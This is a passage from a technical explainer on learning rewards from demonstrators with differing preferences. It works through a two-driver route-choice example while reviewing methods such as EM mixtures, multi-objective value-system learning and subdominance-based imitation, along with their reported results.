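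Planning horizons could even explain why the two invented drivers choose differently. A driver loses the minutes on C today, while the harm from a crash can last for years. If both drivers put λ = 5 on that harm but the hurried driver gives later harm a tenth of the weight, the hurried driver chooses as if λ were 0.5. An engineer can't tell from the trips whether this is impatience that should be respected or short-sightedness the driver would like help with. Yao and colleagues left for future work the case where both rewards and horizons differ.

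### Bounds on the hurried and the cautious driver

Feasible sets give the clearest test of the shared-reward assumption. Suppose the hurried driver always takes A, the cautious driver always takes C, and an engineer declares the same bound for both.

| Bound on each driver, in minutes | λ allowed by A | λ allowed by C | λ in both sets | Best route for those λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Up to 1 | 3.5 or more | None | None |
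| 1 | Up to 1.33 | 3 or more | None | None |
| 3 | Up to 2 | 2 or more | 2 | B |
| 4 | Up to 2.33 | 1.5 or more | 1.5 to 2.33 | B |
| 7.5 | Up to 3.5 | 0.5 or more | 0.5 to 3.5 | A or B |
| 15 | Up to 5 | Any | 0 to 5 | A, B or C |

With tight bounds, no λ satisfies them. As they loosen, the first λ to do so is 2, where A and C are equally good and B is three minutes better than either. For bounds between 3 and 5, every λ that satisfies them makes B the best route. B may be a fair compromise, but an engineer who trusted the model would conclude that both drivers wanted B and repeatedly failed to take it.

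Unequal bounds can instead make one driver the expert. If the engineer declares a bound of 0 for the hurried driver and 7.5 for the cautious one, λ must lie between 0.5 and 1, and A is best. For the same trips, bounds of 15 for the hurried driver and 0 for the cautious one put λ between 3.5 and 5, and C is best.

When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild values and tightening them gradually while monitoring the results. With these two drivers, tightening a common bound as far as possible gives λ = 2, which is neither driver's value. To pick one reward from a larger set, they choose the one that scores the average demonstrator furthest above a baseline policy that should be clearly worse, such as random choice. This rule also fails here, because choosing among the three routes at random averages 24.3 minutes and 3.3 units of risk, which is better than the drivers'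 average of 25 minutes and 3.5 units. Random choice therefore scores higher than the demonstrators under every surviving λ, and the engineer should take this as a sign of a problem.

### When an empty set indicates disagreement

If all the drivers share one λ and every bound is correct, that λ belongs to every driver's set, so the joint set cannot be empty. An empty joint set therefore means that the drivers have different weights, that a bound is too tight, or that the model of costs is wrong, for example because it omits the weather or uses risk scores that the drivers don't believe.

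The set can be empty only if the engineer restricts what rewards may depend on. Kim and colleagues let each combination of situation and action have its own reward, so their set always includes the reward that is the same everywhere. It also includes a reward that is equal for A and C and lower for B, under which both drivers are perfect. Requiring the reward to be −(minutes + λ × risk), with λ at least zero, rules out both of these rewards.

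The bounds also need support from outside the disputed trips. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that measures people's behaviour in tasks where the reward is known, including a study that used the fact that hitting obstacles is bad to estimate driving skill. An engineer studying route choice could use roads that differ only in travel time, where everyone who values time agrees on the best one. If each driver loses about 0.3 minutes a trip to mistakes there, an explanation that requires both drivers to lose 3 minutes on every disputed trip looks doubtful, though it remains possible because someone may know one part of town much better than another.

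The engineer can test for that by showing both drivers a map of all three routes with their times and risks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise suggests experiments that change people's environment and record how they respond. A driver who switches from C to A probably didn't know about A, while one who stays on C probably prefers C. This test still relies on the normative assumption that people who learn of a route they would like better will usually take it.

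## Learning separate preferences for different demonstrators

If something like the map test shows that two drivers want different things, a learner can estimate several λs instead of one. The simplest way is to run IRL on each driver's trips alone. This works for someone with many trips between varied places, but two or three trips barely constrain λ. Most methods therefore also use other drivers' data, as MA-BC does with recorded turns. They differ in what they assume the drivers have in common.

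### Sorting trips into groups

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, assumed that a set of unlabelled trips came from a few different "intentions", each with its own reward. Their method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between sorting the trips and fitting the rewards:

1. Choose a number of groups, and guess each group's weights and its share of the trips.
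2. For each trip, calculate how probable it is under each group's weights and multiply by the group's share. Scale the results to add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the trip belongs to each group.
3. Refit each group's weights by IRL, counting every trip in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. Update the shares in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the weights stop changing.

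Step 3 can use any of several IRL methods for the fitting. Once the groups are settled, step 2 can also identify the likely intention behind a new trip. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues demonstrated their ideas by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator. The latent-class models of transport research use the same idea, but they model a choice between listed options instead of using IRL.

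Suppose the hurried driver takes A four times and B once, the cautious driver takes C four times and B once, and nobody records who drove. The learner uses the exponential route formula with the weight on minutes fixed at 1. It starts with equal shares and guesses λ = 1 for group 1 and λ = 4 for group 2.

| Trip | Probability in group 1 | Probability in group 2 | Chance that the trip belongs to group 1 |
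|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49.8% | 0.003% | 99.99% |
| B | 49.8% | 26.9% | 65% |
| C | 0.3% | 73.1% | 0.5% |

Weighting the trips by these proportions gives group 1 an average risk score of 5.25, which corresponds to a λ of 0.63, and group 2 an average of 1.30, which corresponds to a λ of 4.37. After one round, both guesses are closer to the drivers' true values of 0.5 and 5.

Later rounds change little, because the two groups together already predict almost exactly the recorded proportions of A, B and C. But other pairs of groups fit just as well. For example, group 1 could have a λ of 0.77 and account for both trips on B, while group 2 has a very large λ and always takes C. The ten trips give only two independent proportions, which are too few to determine the model's three unknowns (two values of λ and one share), and more trips between the same two places would not add a third.

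Knowing which trips belong to the same driver fixes this. The learner then multiplies the probabilities of each driver's five trips before step 2, which makes the driver's group almost certain. One round gives λ values of 0.54 and 4.19, and further rounds don't change them. They differ from the true values only because five trips are a small sample. A single trip on B still wouldn't help identify a new driver's group, because at these values both groups take B 20% of the time.

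EM also depends on its starting guesses. If both groups start with the same λ and equal shares, EM assigns half of every trip to each group, and the groups remain identical after every refit. Here they would settle at a λ of about 1.6, where the model gives B a probability of 84%, though only 20% of trips used it. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) avoids arbitrary guesses by first clustering the demonstrations by their features. Trips on A and C differ greatly in minutes and risk, so they would start in different groups. On a real network, the first clusters might instead separate short journeys from long ones, and EM would have to undo that.

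### An open number of groups

Adding a group never makes the best possible fit worse, since the new group can copy an old one. With enough groups, each driver has their own, and the method reduces to fitting each driver separately. How well the groups fit the training trips therefore cannot determine the right number of groups.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) uses a Dirichlet process, which does not fix the number of groups in advance. Each new trip joins an existing group with probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new group with probability proportional to a concentration parameter. If that parameter is 1 and the first nine trips have split five and four, the tenth has a prior probability of 50% for the first group, 40% for the second and 10% for a new one. The learner multiplies each of these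 by the likelihood of the trip under that group's weights.

The rest of the method is Bayesian IRL, which estimates a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best value. Choi and Kim sampled from that distribution by repeatedly proposing changed weights and accepting or rejecting them based on their probability. They reported that the method performed better than earlier ones.

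The engineer still has to choose the parameter, which affects the number of groups indirectly. With the parameter at 1, the rule alone gives an average of about three groups for 10 trips and seven or eight for 1,000, whatever the drivers want. Enough evidence can override that expectation, but a few trips per driver may not.

### One population instead of several groups

The surveys of riders and motorists found a wide spread of tradeoff rates, and their results don't imply that the rates fall into distinct groups. A learner can instead assume that each driver's λ comes from one distribution over the population. Drivers with many trips help the learner estimate this distribution, which it then uses as its starting belief, or prior, about drivers with few. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf developed this idea in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011). Their method handles both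 several experts attempting one task and one expert attempting several, and the form of the prior expresses how closely related the experts or tasks are.

With the wrong prior, the learner can recommend a compromise that few people want. Suppose the learner's prior for λ is a bell curve with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1, but most drivers resemble either the hurried or the cautious one. After the hurried driver's first trip on A, the most probable λ is about 1.07, and the learner still recommends B. A second trip on A lowers this to about 0.76, and the learner switches to recommending A. The error is brief because choosing A is strong evidence of a low λ. It would last longer if the learner observed journeys where the fastest road is also the safest, since those trips provide almost no evidence about the driver's tradeoff.

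### A shared reward with a personal part

Demonstrators may agree about the main goal and differ in style. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, use the example of tennis players who all want to win, some by rushing the net and others by counter-punching. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), models the reward behind each strategy as a sum:

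reward for strategy i = task reward + αᵢ × (strategy reward i),

where αᵢ sets how much the strategy counts. The task reward is the same for everybody. Neural networks represent all the parts, and training is adversarial, as in the deep IRL study of Shanghai's taxis. A penalty on large strategy rewards pushes whatever the strategies have in common into the task reward.

MSRD's formula closely resembles IRLEED's, but IRLEED treats each demonstrator's deviation from the shared reward as an error and discards it, while MSRD keeps it so that a robot can reproduce that demonstrator's style. In both methods, behaviour alone does not determine how much of a demonstrator's reward is shared and how much is deviation.

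In simulation, Chen and colleagues trained 20 strategies for balancing a pendulum, such as leaning it slightly left or right. The learned task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one, compared with 0.51 for adversarial IRL without the split. On a hopping robot with two strategies, the correlations were 0.943 with the split and 0.89 without it. Learning the strategies together also improved the reward learned for each one. Across the 20 pendulum strategies, these rewards had an average correlation of 0.78 with the true ones, compared with 0.64 when adversarial IRL learned each strategy separately.

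They then asked ten students to guide a robot arm through table-tennis strokes. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls. But the researchers told the students when to push, slice or play topspin, and gave the algorithm the stroke labels, so the differences between strokes did not reflect personal preferences.

Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025), in *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, extended the approach to demonstrators who differ in style and perform poorly. Their method, REPRESENT, first learns a rough policy and reward for each strategy. It then adds increasing amounts of random noise to each policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the resulting fall in reward, and trains the task and strategy rewards to follow these curves. Because noise should make performance worse, the curves show which direction improves performance, and the learner can do better than its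 demonstrators.

The table gives the true task scores in two simulations, where higher is better. Each pair of figures is for strategies 1 and 2.

| Robot | Demonstrations | MSRD | REPRESENT | REPRESENT, task reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,198 and 1,588 | 1,149 and 1,443 | 1,316 and 2,893 | 1,692 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,243 and 1,173 | 1,201 and 1,410 | 3,930 and 3,861 | 3,540 |

REPRESENT beat the demonstrations in every case, but the last column suggests that it did not separate task from style cleanly. A policy trained on a pure task reward should get the highest task score, but the policy for the hopper's second strategy scored 71% higher than the one trained on the task reward, and the policies for both half-cheetah strategies also scored higher. Some of the task reward may have ended up in the strategy rewards, although reinforcement learning is erratic and these are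 averages of only five runs.

The improvement was also much smaller with demonstrations by people. The experimenters used a keyboard to make a simulated arm push a kettle to a burner, either by its body or by its handle. On a scale where perfect performance scores zero, the score rose from −122.9 to −121.9 for one strategy and from −174.5 to −169.2 for the other. The task reward alone reached −106.5. Like MSRD, REPRESENT requires each demonstration to be labeled in advance with the strategy it used.

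Both methods suit tasks with a goal that everyone puts first. MSRD assumes that every demonstration is close to optimal under the task reward, whatever its style. The hurried and the cautious driver share the goal of getting to work, but they trade off time and risk differently. As with IRLEED, the penalty could put the shared λ at 2.75, and a planner using only the shared part would then choose B for everybody. The planner could still serve both drivers by using each one's complete reward.

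### Common objectives and separate weights

Multi-objective IRL makes a weaker assumption, that drivers share only the objectives and may weight them however they like. For a stretch of road, the model is

reward for driver i = wᵢ₁ × objective 1 + wᵢ₂ × objective 2 + …

When an engineer already knows the objectives, such as minutes and crash risk, this is ordinary IRL with separate weights for each driver. When the learner must also infer the objectives, they are ambiguous. They could be minutes and risk, or they could be the two drivers' total costs, minutes + 0.5 × risk and minutes + 5 × risk. If the objectives are the total costs, the hurried driver puts all the weight on the first and the cautious driver puts it all on the second. The predictions are the same either way, but an engineer wouldn't recognise either total cost as time or safety.

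Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this ambiguity by learning the objectives first, from separate data. They call an objective a value, and the function that measures how well a trip serves it a grounding. A person's value system is the set of weights they put on the values. The method has two stages:

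1. For each value, people compare pairs of trips and rate how much better one serves that value than the other. A network fits these ratings with the logit formula. This gives one grounding that everybody shares.
2. For each person, maximum entropy IRL keeps the groundings fixed and adjusts the weights until the learned policy uses each road as often as the person does.

The second stage resembles fitting one driver's λ once the crash-risk scores are known. The shared grounding makes weights comparable across people. If one driver measured comfort by quiet roads and another by smooth ones, a weight of 0.5 on comfort would mean something different for each.

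The researchers tested the method on a version of the Shanghai road network that Zhao and Liang had used, with 714 road segments. Simulated drivers weighed fuel use, comfort and travel time, with faster roads counting as less comfortable. The first stage used 7,000 comparisons drawn from 2,500 trips and recovered the groundings almost perfectly. This was an easy test, because the neural network received the same three quantities as inputs.

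In the second stage, they tried ten sets of weights, one at a time. In every run, the learned policy chose the same routes as the simulated driver, apart from ties, but some of the learned weights were clearly wrong. The last column of the table shows how often the learned and true weights agreed on which of two random trips was better.

| True weights on fuel, comfort and time | Learned weights | Agreement on pairs of trips |
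|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The errors mostly consist of giving fuel weight that belongs to time, or the reverse. On this network, roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so a driver who cares about one behaves much like a driver who cares about the other. In the researchers' other test, a firefighting simulation with two conflicting values, the learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

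Wrong weights do no harm while fuel use and travel time rise and fall together, but they would if a new road changed that. The first driver in the table ignores fuel. Suppose a new road saves one unit of time, uses four more units of fuel and is equally comfortable. The driver would take it, because the time saved is worth 0.67 to them and the extra fuel doesn't matter. Under the learned weights, the road gains 0.45 for time and loses 0.59 for fuel, so the planner would avoid it. On motorways, time and crash risk also tend to fall together, so an engineer who wants to know λ needs trips on which the two conflict.

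Matching routes was also easier than it would be with real drivers, because the learner received each simulated driver's complete policy, which covers what the driver would do from any road in the network, and the drivers never made mistakes. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is still unclear how far the results carry over to real data.

### Limits that no weight can express

They also acknowledge that a weighted sum will not fit everybody. Some drivers have a limit on risk. Suppose a driver refuses any route with a risk score above 3 and otherwise takes the fastest. This driver takes B, exactly like someone with λ = 1.5. If the city opens a road that takes 22 minutes and has a risk score of 3.5, the driver with λ = 1.5 switches to it, because its weighted sum is 27.25, lower than B's 27.5. The driver with the limit stays on B.

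A learner can represent a limit by removing the forbidden routes from the exponential formula and sharing their probability among the rest. Deciding which routes to remove is difficult because banning an unused route always makes the recorded trips more probable. A learner that only seeks the best fit will therefore ban every route that nobody happened to use. Suppose the hurried driver takes A ten times in a row. At λ = 0.5 this has a probability of 13%, and banning B and C raises it to 100%, even though the driver is free to take either and would occasionally have taken B.

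The learner therefore needs stronger evidence before it adds a limit. For example, if the weights predict that a driver will take a route on 10% of trips and the route is allowed, the chance that it never appears in 50 trips is about 0.5%. Data from many drivers help with limits that everyone observes, such as a ban on driving the wrong way down a one-way street, but help less with personal limits, such as a refusal to use motorways. Even strong evidence that a driver never takes a road does not prove a limit, because the driver may not know the road exists.

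### Swiss train passengers

Most of the experiments so far used simulated people whose preferences had the form the method assumed. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) applied a mixture method to choices by real travellers. It used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

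The researchers assumed three values: saving time, saving money and comfort. A route counted as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. In the 28% of cases where a route was better on only one, the model could rank either route as more comfortable. The algorithm jointly learned shared groundings and a set of weights for each group. Like EM, it alternated between assigning people to groups and refitting the weights, but it assigned each person to only the group that best matched their choices. It also made random changes to the groups to escape poor solutions.

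The main measure, representativeness, was the share of a person's choices that their group's weights predicted, averaged over everyone. It was 80.7% with one group, 81.5% with two and 84.5% with three. A second measure, conciseness, was the share of choices on which the two most similar groups disagreed. It was about 43% with three groups, so the groups were clearly distinct.

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Choices predicted |
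|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | Comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | Time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Price | 38 | Price 0.89 | 81.6% |

The researchers used their judgement to choose the number of groups. The algorithm always used as many as it was allowed, up to 12, the most they tried. Two groups scored best on an index they had defined to measure how distinct the groups were and how good the predictions were. But they preferred three, because two groups predicted people's choices hardly better than one.

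Using three groups improves prediction by only about a third of a choice per person, out of nine. Some gain would appear even if the groups meant nothing, because the algorithm assigns each person to a group using the same choices it is then scored on predicting. Someone who chose at random would match a fixed set of weights on 50% of choices on average, but would match the best of three unrelated sets on 64%. Real passengers are more predictable than that, so the effect on them is probably smaller. Assigning people by six of their choices and predicting the other three would show how much of the gain is real, but the study reports no test on choices held back from training.

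The definitions of the values mattered at least as much as the groups. With one group, the model put almost all the weight on comfort. The researchers suggest this may be because comfort was the value the model could partly define for itself. When they relaxed the requirement to respect the definitions, a single group predicted 89.5% of choices, more than three groups had under the strict definitions. But the learned version of "time" then agreed with the intended one on only 64% of comparisons. The large "comfort" group may therefore include people whose preferences the three definitions describe badly, as well as people who care about comfort.

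A neural network with no groups and no named values fitted 96.4% of the choices, but this doesn't show that the passengers mostly agreed. No two people judged the same pair of routes, so the network could have fitted almost everyone by memorising pairs, even if their preferences conflicted. Asking everyone some of the same questions would reveal disagreement directly.

### Groups of people or groups of trips

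The algorithm was not given people's reasons for travelling, but the groups it found were related to them. Business trips made up 23% of the time group, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips made up 16% of the price group, compared with 8% overall. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups reflect real differences, which is reasonable, but the differences may be between kinds of trip rather than between people. A passenger who pays for speed on a business trip might look for the cheapest ticket on a Saturday shopping trip. Each person in the survey had only one trip purpose, so the data cannot show whether anyone would change groups for a different trip. Income also makes the differences harder to interpret, as members of the time group earned about 10% more than average and members of the price group about 9% less.

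The same problem arises with the changeable driver, who has λ = 0.5 in dry weather and λ = 5 on ice. Suppose the driver takes A on five dry days and C on five icy ones, and nobody records the weather. If EM sorts each trip separately, it can put the A trips in one group and the C trips in the other, and an engineer could easily mistake the groups for two people. If EM keeps each driver's trips together, it has to fit a single λ of about 1.5 to all ten. The planner then recommends B every day, and the driver's regret is 1.5 on dry days and 3 on icy ones.

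Keeping a driver's trips together therefore makes sense only if the driver's preferences stay the same from one occasion to the next. If the records include context such as the weather or the errand, a learner can assign each combination of driver and context to a group separately, then check whether all of a driver's combinations fall in the same group. This divides the data further, so a driver with nine trips split evenly across three errands has only three trips for each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) propose weights that change with context, for example for drivers who generally prefer speed but favour sustainability in densely populated areas. They leave open whether a learner can find the boundaries between contexts on its own.

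## Trying to match or beat every demonstrator on every feature

A learner can also avoid estimating anyone's weights. Suppose the city opens a road that takes 28 minutes with a risk score of 1. Route C has the same risk score but takes 30 minutes, so the new road is better for anyone who takes C, whatever their λ. The learner doesn't need to know whether they chose C out of caution or because they knew no other road.

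If one route is no worse than another on every feature, it is also no worse on the weighted sum of the features, as long as no weight is negative. Drivers with a fixed limit on risk also will not object to a route that is no riskier than the one they already take.

The difficulty is that such a route may not exist.

### Guarding against the worst weights

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treated the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent then picks the weights that make this policy look worst beside the demonstrator. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Written with costs, the learner looks for the policy that achieves

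max over policies, min over weights, of Σ weightₖ × (demonstrator's average of feature k − learner's average of feature k).

The worst-case weighting falls entirely on the feature where the learner improves least on the demonstrator, so the learner maximises its smallest improvement. The maximum can't be negative, because copying the demonstrator gives zero. It is positive whenever some policy beats the demonstrator on every feature, whereas feature matching would only equal the demonstrator.

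The algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then moves weight towards the features on which that policy compares badly with the demonstrator, and repeats the process. The result is a random mixture of these policies, as with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast, ignored collisions and had 1.1 collisions per second. Feature matching reproduced that rate, while a learner using the new method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The learner using the new method did neither and drove at medium speed. It behaved the same way with no demonstrator at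 all, so in that case the good driving came from the researchers' decision that speed is good and collisions are bad.

With several demonstrators, the weakness is that the method compares a policy with their average. One trip on A and one on C average 25 minutes and 3.5 units of risk. The best policy by this standard takes B on five trips out of six and C on the sixth, which improves on both averages by 0.83. The hurried driver's weighted total of time and risk is then 25.5, which is better than the 26.75 for the average of the two trips but worse than the 23 for the driver's own trip. The best mixture also depends on the units. If the engineer had used risk scores four times as large, the best policy would be to take B every time.

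### Comparing with each demonstration separately

Ziebart and colleagues replaced the average with a comparison against every demonstration. Their first theorem is that if the learner's behaviour is no worse than a demonstration on every feature, it is also no worse overall under the weights of whoever gave that demonstration. The theorem applies to each demonstration separately, so each can have its own weights. They call behaviour "γ-superhuman" if it is no worse on every feature than a share γ of the demonstrations people would give.

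Maximising γ directly is hard, because a slightly different route may beat exactly as many demonstrations as before and so give the learner no sign of progress. Ziebart and colleagues therefore measure how far the learner is from beating each demonstration. They call this distance subdominance, and for feature k it is

max(0, αₖ × (learner's feature k − demonstration's feature k) + βₖ).

The slope αₖ sets how quickly the penalty grows as the learner falls behind. The margin βₖ keeps the penalty above zero until the learner is ahead by βₖ/αₖ. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and a margin of 1, a learner compared with the 20-minute trip on A has a penalty of 2.5 if it takes 23 minutes, 0.5 if it takes 19 minutes, and none if it takes 18 minutes or less.

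The total for a demonstration is either the sum of these penalties or the largest of them, and the learner minimises the average total over all demonstrations. A relative version divides the learner's feature value by the demonstration's and subtracts 1, instead of taking the difference, so that long journeys don't count for more than short ones.

The margin is useful because a learner that only just beats the recorded trips may do worse than new ones from the same people. It also prevents training from removing the penalty by setting every slope to zero, without improving anything.

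Another theorem shows that, with no margin, the summed subdominance equals the largest amount by which the learner's cost could exceed the demonstrator's when each feature's weight can be anywhere from zero to αₖ. Each slope αₖ is therefore an upper limit on how much feature k could matter to the demonstrator.

### Support vectors and the four steps

A demonstration that the learner beats by more than the margin adds no penalty, and small changes to the learner's behaviour don't change that. Only the remaining demonstrations, called support vectors, influence the result. This makes the method resistant to bad demonstrations. Suppose a third driver took a 40-minute detour with a risk score of 8. The average of the three trips would move to 30 minutes and 5 units of risk, which would change the target for feature matching. Under subdominance with a margin of zero, the detour would not affect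 the choice between A, B and C, because all three routes beat it on both features.

The algorithm keeps two sets of numbers, the slopes and the weights that it plans with. It repeats four steps:

1. Plan the lowest-cost behaviour under the current weights.
2. For each feature, find the support vectors, which are the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't beat by the margin.
3. Raise a feature's slope for each support vector that the behaviour beats on that feature, and lower it for each one that beats the behaviour. A penalty on large slopes keeps them from growing without limit.
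4. Raise the planning weight on a feature for each of its support vectors, by more when the slope is steep.

If many demonstrations are faster than the planned trip or nearly as fast, the weight on minutes rises and the next plan is faster.

The number of support vectors also indicates how well the result will generalise to new demonstrations. For the version that uses the largest penalty, the expected γ is at least 1 minus the share of training demonstrations that are support vectors. With 200 demonstrations and 30 support vectors, the learner should match or beat at least 85% of new demonstrations on every feature, on average. This is because the learned behaviour beats the other 170 demonstrations and would have been the same if any one of them had been left out of training. The bound holds only if new demonstrations come from the same population as the training demonstrations. For the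 two drivers, the bound is zero if the learner takes A, B or C, because both of their trips are then support vectors.

### Moving a cursor

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on people moving a computer cursor to a circular target. Twenty people each performed 300 of these tasks, 200 for training and 100 for testing. The six features were the squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

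Movements learned with the subdominance method matched or beat 78% of the test demonstrations on all six features. Movements planned with weights from maximum entropy IRL matched or beat 50%, which rose to 72% when the slowest demonstrations were removed from the training data. Removing them gradually made the subdominance method worse, because it removed support vectors that resembled the test data.

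The task is very small, and the computer's planned path is a straight line, so it beats almost every human movement on the three sideways features without any learning. The main tradeoff left is between reaching the target sooner and moving more slowly. Everyone was trying to do the same thing, so the experiment is good evidence that the method copes with uneven skill, but it is little evidence of how the method handles people who want different things. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the learner knew how the cursor moves, and left problems with discrete choices, such as road networks, to later work.

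### When no route beats both trips

None of the routes A, B and C is as good as both drivers' trips on every feature. The table compares each route with one trip on A and one on C, using the summed version with no margin. The first three columns of figures use a slope of 1 on both features.

| Route | Subdominance against A | Subdominance against C | Mean, equal slopes | Mean, risk slope doubled |
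|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For example, B is three minutes slower than A and two units riskier than C. With equal slopes, A and B tie. Doubling the slope on risk makes B the best.

If the slope is 1 on minutes and a on risk, the means are 2.5a for A, 1.5 + a for B and 5 for C. A is best when a is below 1, B when it is between 1 and 3.5, and C when it is above 3.5. Each route is best over the same range of λ. When no route dominates, the slopes determine the tradeoff, so an engineer who sets them by hand is choosing a λ for everybody. The tradeoff also depends on the number of trips on each route. With three trips on A for every one on C, a slope of a has the same effect as a λ of a/3.

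The algorithm learns its slopes from the data, but this doesn't settle the matter fairly. With a margin of 1 and the slopes that minimise the summed penalty, A and C tie at 1.5 and B comes last at about 1.55. The small extra penalty on large slopes then breaks the tie, but which driver gets their own route would depend on the engineer's technical choice of how to measure subdominance. Using differences favours A, and using the relative version favours C.

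Route B also does badly on γ, the measure that the method aims to maximise. Routes A and C each equal one of the two trips, so each has a γ of 50%. B does not match either trip on both features, so its γ is zero. Yet B is the only one of the three routes that leaves neither driver with a regret above 3.

The learned slopes also don't necessarily reflect how much anyone cares about a feature. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applied subdominance to automated predictions, such as whether a household earns more than $50,000 a year. The features were the error rate and three conflicting measures of unfairness between groups. In one test, the slopes were 63 for the error rate and 36 for one of the unfairness measures, but only about 5 or 6 for the other two. The simulated demonstrators had already optimised the two features with steep slopes, and Memarrast and colleagues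 explain that the learner needed steeper slopes there because those features were harder to improve on. A steep slope may therefore be a clue to what the demonstrators were aiming for, but it also depends on their skill and on the units.

### Behaviour that each demonstrator would accept

People often settle for good enough instead of looking for the best, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, assume that each demonstrator has hidden weights on the features and a hidden threshold, and accepts any behaviour whose cost is below the threshold. The weights and thresholds can differ between demonstrations, for example because of the weather or fatigue. If the learner has zero subdominance against a demonstration, the demonstrator must accept the learner's behaviour, because its cost is no higher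 than that of the demonstration, which they already found acceptable.

This idea could allow a compromise. Suppose the hurried driver accepts any cost below 25 and the cautious driver any cost below 40. Route B has a cost of 24.5 for the hurried driver and 38 for the cautious one, so both would accept it, although it doesn't dominate either trip. But the recorded trips don't show what the thresholds are. If the hurried driver's threshold were 24, B would be unacceptable, yet the recorded trip on A would look the same. The method can therefore guarantee acceptance only where the learner dominates the demonstration.

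Shah and colleagues also removed the planning step. Their method trains a neural-network policy directly by reinforcement learning:

1. Let the current policy attempt the task several times.
2. Compare the features of each attempt with the demonstrations and find the support vectors.
3. Calculate the subdominance of each attempt.
4. Adjust the policy so that attempts with low subdominance become more likely.

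The policy can respond to context without a formula for how context changes the weights. Other versions compare short portions of the attempts and demonstrations, so the learner can still use a skilful stretch of an otherwise poor performance. One version learns its own features from judgements of which demonstrations are acceptable.

A partly trained policy produced 100 demonstrations for each of five simulated tasks. People also produced demonstrations of a lunar lander, using a game controller. The acceptance ratio in the table is the rate at which the learner matches or beats a demonstration on every feature, divided by the rate at which a randomly chosen demonstration does so. The return is the task's own score, which the learner never received. The new method's figures are for the version that practises in the simulator and compares whole attempts.

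| Task | Acceptance ratio | Best rival's ratio | Demonstrators' return | Return | Best rival's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 2.64 | 2.24 | 116 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.02 | 113 | 268 | 256 |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 6.40 | 858 | 1,470 | 2,657 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.93 | 3.99 | 686 | 1,591 | 1,595 |
| Walker | 1.44 | 8.73 | 891 | 1,688 | 526 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | – | – | 173 | 193 | −75 |

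The method's main advantage is consistency. Its acceptance ratio was above 1 on all five simulated tasks, while every rival method had a ratio of zero on at least one. On three of the tasks, though, at least one rival had a much higher ratio. The result with human demonstrations is encouraging but fragile, since four other versions of the same method scored between −487 and 6 with those demonstrations.

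A high acceptance ratio doesn't ensure good performance. On the lunar lander with simulated demonstrations, the version with learned features had the highest ratio, 2.24, but an average return of −269, far below the demonstrators' 113. This may be because the features add up over time, so an attempt that ends early in a crash can have low totals on all of them. On the hopper, the rival with a ratio of 6.40 also had a lower return than its demonstrators, 601 compared with 858.

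These experiments don't include people with known disagreements either. All the simulated demonstrations for each task came from one policy with one true reward, and Shah and colleagues left for future work those tasks where acceptability is subjective.

### Keeping a mixture of behaviours

A single behaviour can't dominate both a trip on A and a trip on C, but a policy that sometimes takes each might be a better comparison. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) pair samples of the learner's behaviour with individual demonstrations to support distinct styles instead of one compromise.

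*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing policy and tries to improve it for every user. Each user ranks a set of behaviours. The method moves probability from one behaviour to another only if every user ranks the second at least as high as the first, so no user's expected reward can fall under any reward function consistent with their ranking.

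One test of the new method used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal. Two simulated users both preferred short paths, but only one wanted to avoid certain grey regions. Training on a weighted combination of the two users' true rewards improved one user's results by 0.84 standard deviations and worsened the other's by 0.40. The new method improved both users' results, by 0.62 and 0.44 standard deviations.

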